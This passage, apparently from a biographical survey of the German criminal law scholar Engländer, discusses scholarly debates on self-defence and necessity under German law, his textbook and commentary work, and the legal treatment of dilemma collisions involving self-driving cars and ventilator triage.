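Engländer and Rückert accept the duty of restraint between spouses, but because the helper's power is accessory to the victim's, they hold that the duty binds a helper only if it binds the victim. If a woman attacks a stranger and her husband comes to the stranger's aid, the husband may use full force, because the stranger owes her no special restraint. If she attacks her husband and a stranger helps him, the stranger must be as restrained as the husband. Mitsch decides both cases the opposite way because he treats the duty as personal to the spouse. His solution gives the stranger in the first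 case less protection just because the only person nearby is married to the attacker. Mitsch replies that victims always bear the consequences of having an unsuitable helper, for example one who is too weak.

Hardly anyone now thinks that an owner may shoot a fruit thief. Hefendehl gives the usual explanation in his lecture notes for Freiburg students, which is that the legal order is not worth defending if doing so causes harm wholly out of proportion to the harm threatened. He warns against extending this exception, which probably no longer applies if a defender seriously injures someone to protect about 50 euros.

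Engländer cannot give this explanation, because on his account nobody is defending the legal order. According to Kaspar, he instead limits the right from outside, through a principle of solidarity that he also derives from interests. Even an attacker who is responsible for the attack has an interest in the law forbidding an extremely disproportionate defence. Presumably people who are not attackers can accept this limit too, since almost anyone might do something stupid at eighteen or have a son who does.

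Kaspar replies that the same reasoning supports a stricter limit, since people who would not want to die for an apple would probably not want to die for a bicycle either. This is a serious problem for Engländer, because self-interest does not clearly support limiting defence only in extreme cases. People also want to keep their bicycles, and it is hard to know how they would balance the two interests. The Dresden study suggests that many would want defence to be more proportionate than section 32 now requires.

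### Guiltless attackers and forced statements

A psychotic man who attacks passengers on a train acts unlawfully but without guilt. Most lawyers treat this as an attack under section 32 and expect the passengers to get out of his way if they can. The case is harder for a theory based on rights, because it is unclear what it means to enforce a duty against someone who cannot understand it. Engländer asks whether an attack requires a breach of duty, guilt or even intention, and considers objections to requiring that the attacker be capable of guilt. If section 32 did not apply, the passengers could still rely on defensive necessity, as they could against a dog, but their response would have to be in some proportion to the danger.

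A kidnapping in Frankfurt in 2002 made the case of the forced statement famous in Germany. Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy head of the city's police, had an officer threaten the kidnapper with pain to find out where the missing boy was. The boy was already dead. The constitution protects human dignity absolutely, and most lawyers conclude that the state may never torture. Engländer asks whether the reasons for this ban also apply to a private person, such as the boy's father, and sets the dignity of the attacker against that of the victim.

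Some scholars avoid the conflict by denying that torture is a "defence". The 2023 draft does not settle the matter, since it introduces the usual limits with "in particular", which leaves room for others. Engländer and Rückert criticised this as too vague. Mitsch answers that a closed list would have forced the group to take a side on torture, and that nobody could list every conceivable case.

### Police officers and private helpers

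The modern state normally reserves the use of force to its own officials. Engländer therefore asks how far a private person may still defend someone else once the police are there. An officer may be present but decide not to intervene, or may lack the power to do so because the only effective measure would be disproportionate. If a bystander could then use that measure, private people could do what the police may not. If the officer's decision binds the bystander, the victim loses the bystander's help merely because an officer is present.

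It is also disputed whether an officer may rely on section 32 when police law forbids a measure. Some hold that officers keep the rights every citizen has, others that police law alone applies. On a compromise view, the officer breaks police law but commits no crime. Engländer examines all three views and asks whether the state's greater strength, or the danger that it will abuse its power, could explain why its officials may do less than a passer-by.

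### Is the defender acting for the state?

The constitution binds the state directly and private people only indirectly, so whether it requires a proportionate defence depends partly on whether the defence is the state's act or the defender's. In 1974 the public lawyer Jürgen Schwabe argued that the attacker's basic rights apply directly, because the state authorises the defender to injure the attacker and obliges the attacker to put up with it. Schwabe writes in *Notwehrbefugnis und Grundrechte*, a critique of Engländer's book, that nobody had engaged with this thesis before Engländer, apart from one reply in 1974.

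Engländer rejects this, arguing that the state does not take part in an act merely by allowing it, since otherwise every legal act would count as an act of the state. Schwabe replies that he means only acts that damage something the constitution protects. In his example, if the state raises a factory's emissions limit from 50 units to 70, the neighbours are complaining about an act of the state, the new permission. He also imagines a section 32 without the word "necessary". An owner could then shoot an intruder whom he could have chased off with his fists, and Schwabe finds it strange to think that the constitution would have no bearing on that law.

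Engländer adds that the defender's permission does not increase the attacker's duties, because the attacker was already forbidden to hurt the victim. This is doubtful, because when the law permits an owner to shoot at a thief, the thief loses the right he would otherwise have to defend himself against the shot. Schwabe's argument is stronger here, but it shows only that section 32 has to pass a constitutional test, which it might well pass.

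Kaspar reaches a similar result from the prevailing view. He argues that a defender who also helps to deter crime is doing the state's work and should have to act proportionately, as the state must. He thus uses the prevailing view to argue against the harsh rule it is supposed to explain. He keeps protecting the legal order as a secondary purpose of defence and proposes a new clause that would exclude an obviously disproportionate defence. His argument does not apply to Engländer's theory, because there the defender does no work for the state.

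Klingbeil (2017) goes further in *Die Not- und Selbsthilferechte*, distinguishing rights of self-help, which people exercise in their own name, from emergency rights, which they exercise in the name of the state as its "extended arm". On this view, Carl stands in for the absent police officer, whereas for Engländer he stands in for Anna. Her refusal would then presumably count for less, because police officers do not normally need a victim's permission to stop a robbery. Klingbeil's view makes it easier to explain why a private person may use force in a state that claims a monopoly on it, while Engländer's makes it easier to explain why that person may use more force than the police.

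According to Kaspar, the view that the defender protects only the victim had gained further support by 2013, but the courts and most scholars still hold that the defender also protects the legal order. The 2023 draft has moved the discussion from the purpose of section 32 to its wording. Mitsch does not expect the legislature to take notice of the draft within the lifetimes of his group's older members.

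## Textbook, commentary and articles since 2009

Since taking the chair at Passau in 2009, Engländer has written a good deal about what the law is and how to apply it. He began co-writing a long-established textbook and later took it over, and he explained self-defence and necessity in a commentary for practitioners. His 2016 article applying the rules on necessity to self-driving cars drew several replies.

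### A textbook for the state examination

In Germany's first state examination, law students get an invented case, often with misconduct by several people in quick succession, and have a few hours to write an opinion on who has committed which offence. A German textbook therefore has to teach both the legal definitions and the right order in which to discuss them.

The special part of criminal law contains the specific offences. Johannes Wessels started the textbook *Strafrecht Besonderer Teil 1* ("Criminal Law, Special Part 1"), which covers offences against the person and the community, from homicide to forgery. Hettinger, Engländer's teacher in Mainz, continued it.

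Engländer became a co-author with the 41st edition (Wessels, Hettinger and Engländer 2017). Hettinger writes in the foreword that he was very pleased by this and that Engländer had long known the book. Engländer took over the whole second part, on offences against the community, so that readers could still tell which author to cite.

The foreword also shows why such a book needs a new edition almost every year. In the two years before it appeared, the legislature had made it an offence to deal in stolen data, completely rewritten the provision on sexual assault and again changed the rules on resisting police officers. The Bundestag had just voted to punish illegal car races. A planned reform of the homicide offences had failed, so the chapter on homicide could keep its basic structure.

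By the 47th edition (2023), Engländer was writing ten of the twelve chapters. Engländer and Hettinger list some of the new decisions they added. One concerned whether a man who drove his car into a crowd in the town of Volkmarsen had used "means dangerous to the public", one of the features that distinguish murder from other intentional killings. Another concerned the line between helping with a suicide, which is not an offence in itself, and killing someone at their request, which is. Several local courts had also ruled on whether climate protesters who glue themselves to the road are guilty of coercion.

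The April 2025 edition of *Strafrecht Besonderer Teil 1* names Engländer as its author and covers the law up to the beginning of January 2025 (Engländer, 2025). As in earlier editions, the chapters open with a case and a short solution. Most of the cases follow decisions of the highest courts, so students get used to the way judges argue. For the important offences, the book also outlines the points to check in an exam. Many more people will probably learn criminal law from this book than will read the thesis on the defence of others.

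### Commentary and an edited volume

A statutory commentary explains a code section by section and phrase by phrase, including the court decisions and scholarly disputes about each phrase. Its paragraphs are numbered, so a judge who wonders whether an attack was still "present" when the defender struck can look up that word, find the earlier cases and cite the exact paragraph. Commentators influence the law partly by saying which opinion prevails and which arguments deserve a reply.

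Engländer wrote on self-defence and necessity in the commentary on the Criminal Code edited by Holger Matt and Joachim Renzikowski. He disagrees with the Federal Court of Justice about the purpose of section 32, which makes the task slightly awkward, because he can argue for his own view but defence lawyers also need to know what the court will say.

Engländer also edited *Strafverteidigung – Grundlagen und Stolpersteine* (2012) ("Criminal Defence: Foundations and Stumbling Blocks") with Christian Fahl, Helmut Satzger and Sabine Swoboda. The volume came out of a symposium for Werner Beulke, a colleague at Passau who had continued Wessels's textbook on the general part.

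### The self-driving car

Engländer's 2016 article in the *Zeitschrift für Internationale Strafrechtsdogmatik*, an online criminal law journal, is about what a manufacturer may program a self-driving car to do when somebody will die whichever way it goes. Suppose a lorry sheds its load just in front of the car. The passenger will die unless the car swerves onto the pavement, where it will kill a pedestrian.

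German lawyers debated such choices long before cars had computers. Wörner (2019), in *Der Weichensteller 4.0*, starts from a case Hans Welzel published in 1951, in which a runaway goods wagon is heading for a full passenger train. A railwayman switches the points at the last moment, and the wagon instead kills three men working on a siding. Engländer went back to a similar case about a motorist that Josef Kohler described in 1915.

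Nearly all German lawyers think that the railwayman acts unlawfully. In their view, section 34 does not justify him, because lives may not be weighed against each other, however many people are on the train. Section 35 does not excuse him either, because it covers only people who save themselves or someone close to them. Most would still excuse him under an unwritten rule for people in a tragic situation with no good option. To show the rule's limits, Wörner uses Engländer's example of a driver who cannot stop because he was going far too fast. The driver cannot rely on the rule, since he caused the danger himself.

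If the railwayman leaves the points alone, he does nothing wrong, although many more people die. German law lets a person harm an uninvolved third party only in exceptional cases. Otherwise, that person has to let events take their course.

Engländer applies the same rules to the people who program the car, and he rejects attempts to relax the ban on weighing lives. Mitsch (2018), in *Die Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, quotes his conclusion that the manufacturer has a duty to program the car so that it does not save its user's life by sacrificing another road user's. The only exception is for a road user who caused the danger. The manufacturer may then be able to rely on defensive necessity, the rule that also lets people injure a dog that attacks them.

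This may leave the passenger worse off in a self-driving car than at the wheel, at least in this very rare situation. If she had been driving and had swerved into the pedestrian to save her own life, section 35 would probably have excused her. The excuse would have spared her punishment without giving her a right to kill. It does not cover the programmer, because he is in no danger and she is a stranger to him. Wörner adds that the excuse is for people who act under extreme pressure, whereas a programmer has time to think.

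### Permitted risk

Eric Hilgendorf, the second examiner of Engländer's doctoral thesis, wants to solve all these cases with permitted risk. The law accepts some dangerous conduct because it is useful, and ordinary road traffic is the usual example. A programmer doesn't know who will be standing on the pavement in three years. He sets a general rule that reduces the number of deaths and makes everyone who uses the roads safer.

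Wörner replies with a case in which five teenagers run into the road and the car can avoid them only by killing a mother and her child. Whoever programs the car to swerve has decided that two people may die for five, even if he will never know their names. Wörner thinks only the legislature could permit this, and that the constitution would not let it. In 2005 the Bundestag passed a law allowing the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down a year later because it would have let the state treat the innocent people on board as mere objects in a rescue operation.

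Engländer also refuses to call the swerve a permitted risk. He does apply the idea when the car stays in its lane and someone dies as a result, because he thinks the remaining deaths don't justify giving up a technology that makes the roads much safer. Wörner agrees with that reasoning but thinks the programmer needs no such defence, since staying in the lane is lawful anyway, just as it is lawful for a railwayman to leave the points alone.

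Engländer's explanation seems better on this point. The railwayman did not build the wagon or set it rolling, whereas the manufacturer put the car on the road knowing that such accidents could happen, so it needs a justification for doing so.

Hilgendorf's argument is a bigger problem for Engländer than for Wörner, who relies on human dignity, because Engländer's theory of rights starts from self-interest. A person who doesn't know whether she will be one of the five or one of the two has an interest in a rule that saves the five. Engländer could answer that people know something about their position, and that someone who always walks gains little from a rule that saves passengers rather than pedestrians.

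He could also use an example that Wörner takes from Jan Joerden, another critic of Hilgendorf's solution, in which five patients could live if a healthy person died and gave them his organs. A rule allowing this would save lives too, but most people would then be afraid to go near a hospital. These answers are fairly convincing when the choice is between passengers and pedestrians, but weaker when all seven people are on foot and any of them could have been in either group.

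Weigend (2017), in *Notstandsrecht für selbstfahrende Autos?*, proposes a different solution. He argues that the programmer may not make the car kill either the people ahead or the person at the side. Because the programmer can fulfil only one of these two duties, he acts lawfully whichever he chooses, and he could even let a random generator decide. Wörner objects that the duties do not collide, because the programmer could fulfil both by not programming the car at all. To save the people ahead, he has to give the car a command to swerve, which amounts to killing the person at the side.

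The distinction between acting and letting things happen is much clearer for a railwayman at a set of points than for a programmer. A programmer who makes the car brake and stay in its lane has also given it a command. Weigend is right about that, and it weakens any argument that simply transfers the railwayman's case to the car. But if a random generator determined the car's course, the car would sometimes kill a pedestrian who had been in no danger until it turned towards her, and it would be hard to explain to her family why she was included in the draw.

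### What the car cannot see

Mitsch's main objection is to the exception, for which Engländer assumes that a car can recognise who caused the danger. Mitsch finds no sign in the article that Engländer sees this as a problem. Weigend had given the example of a man who may be in the road because he is drunk, has had heart failure or is a police officer on duty. The car's sensors can hardly tell which. In 2017 Volker Erb, who examined Engländer's habilitation, went further and called computers that could assess complex situations legally "completely utopian". Computers have since become much better at legal reasoning, but the man's appearance still would not show a car why he is in the road.

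The objection is weaker than it seems. If the car cannot determine who caused the danger, the manufacturer can leave out the exception and keep the main rule. Some passengers would then die even though the law would have allowed the car to save them. That is a real drawback, but the program would not wrong anyone outside the car.

Mitsch also describes cases that depend on facts a program based on section 34 alone would miss. In one, a four-year-old has run across the road after his ball, and his mother is standing on the other side. The car has to pass an obstacle and will hit one of them. The mother waves desperately to show that it should hit her. A human driver could see this and respond. Mitsch thinks that her consent would justify injuring her, and that consent and necessity together would justify even killing her. In another case, the car must hit either an armed robber or the robber's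 victim. Hitting the robber would be a lawful defence of the victim, unless the man with the gun is actually a police officer making an arrest.

Some of Mitsch's questions concern the whole debate. Necessity requires a present danger, but there is none while the programmer is at work. When he makes a car swerve into pedestrians, he also creates a danger for them rather than averting one. And those who develop, sell and license the cars could avoid all such collisions by keeping the cars off the road, which nobody wants. These points make it even harder to justify the swerve under section 34, so they support Engländer's result but cast doubt on his reasoning.

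Mitsch recommends judging whether an act should count as lawful by considering whether it would be acceptable for the person it harms to lose the right of self-defence, a test he had not seen anyone in the debate use. If the car may lawfully swerve onto the pavement, the pedestrian has to put up with it, and a friend who wrecks the car to save her cannot claim to be defending her against an unlawful attack. Few people would accept that, so the test seems to favour Engländer, at least when the pedestrian had nothing to do with the danger.

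Such dilemmas are also much rarer than the literature about them suggests. Wörner mentions two fatal accidents that brought the subject to public attention. In 2016 a Tesla's autopilot misidentified a white lorry trailer as a high advertising sign and tried to drive under it, killing the driver. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car failed to detect a woman pushing her bicycle across a dark road. Both accidents involved recognition errors rather than a choice between two lives. In cases like these, Wörner does accept permitted risk as a possible defence for a programmer who has done the work properly.

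### The Ethics Commission and the law of 2021

The federal transport minister set up an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which first met in September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. In June 2017 it published twenty rules. The commission prohibited any choice between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, as well as setting victims off against each other. It also ruled that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not, which is very close to Engländer's result for the passenger and the pedestrian.

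However, the commission also said that it may be justifiable to program cars in general to reduce the number of injuries, and Hilgendorf could agree with that. This position is not easy to reconcile with the ban on setting victims off against each other, unless one distinguishes between lowering everyone's risk in advance and choosing between particular people in an emergency, a distinction Wörner rejects.

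Germany's law on autonomous driving, passed in the summer of 2021, requires self-driving cars to have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above all other interests. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The law does not specify whether five people may count for more than two, or whether a car may put its passenger before a pedestrian. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, therefore refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. Lawyers still have to answer these questions from the general rules on necessity, as Engländer did five years before the act.

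### The pandemic, Popper and Weber

Doctors faced a related problem in the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2020 Engländer and Till Zimmermann wrote about pandemic "rescue killings" for the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*, a weekly law journal. If two patients arrive together and only one ventilator is free, the doctor has a duty to help each of them but can fulfil only one, so most lawyers think the doctor may choose. The case is harder if the ventilator is already keeping one patient alive and a second arrives with much better prospects, because the doctor would have to disconnect the first to save the second. Under the rule that Engländer applied to cars, this would probably be unlawful. Critics of such a rule can reply that the first patient then survives only because he fell ill a day earlier.

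LMU Munich also mentions recent work by Engländer on Popper's defence of liberal democracy, written in view of the return of authoritarian thinking. Popper thought political philosophers had wasted their time asking who should rule. He asked instead how citizens can remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and he valued democracy because it lets them do so. A difficulty today is that an elected government can gradually take over the courts and broadcasters while still holding elections, so voters keep the right to remove it but have less and less chance of succeeding.

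In November 2021 Engländer replied to the political scientist Andreas Anter on the blog of the university's Center for Advanced Studies, with critical remarks about Max Weber's importance for political science today. In his doctoral thesis he had already disagreed with Weber about value judgements.
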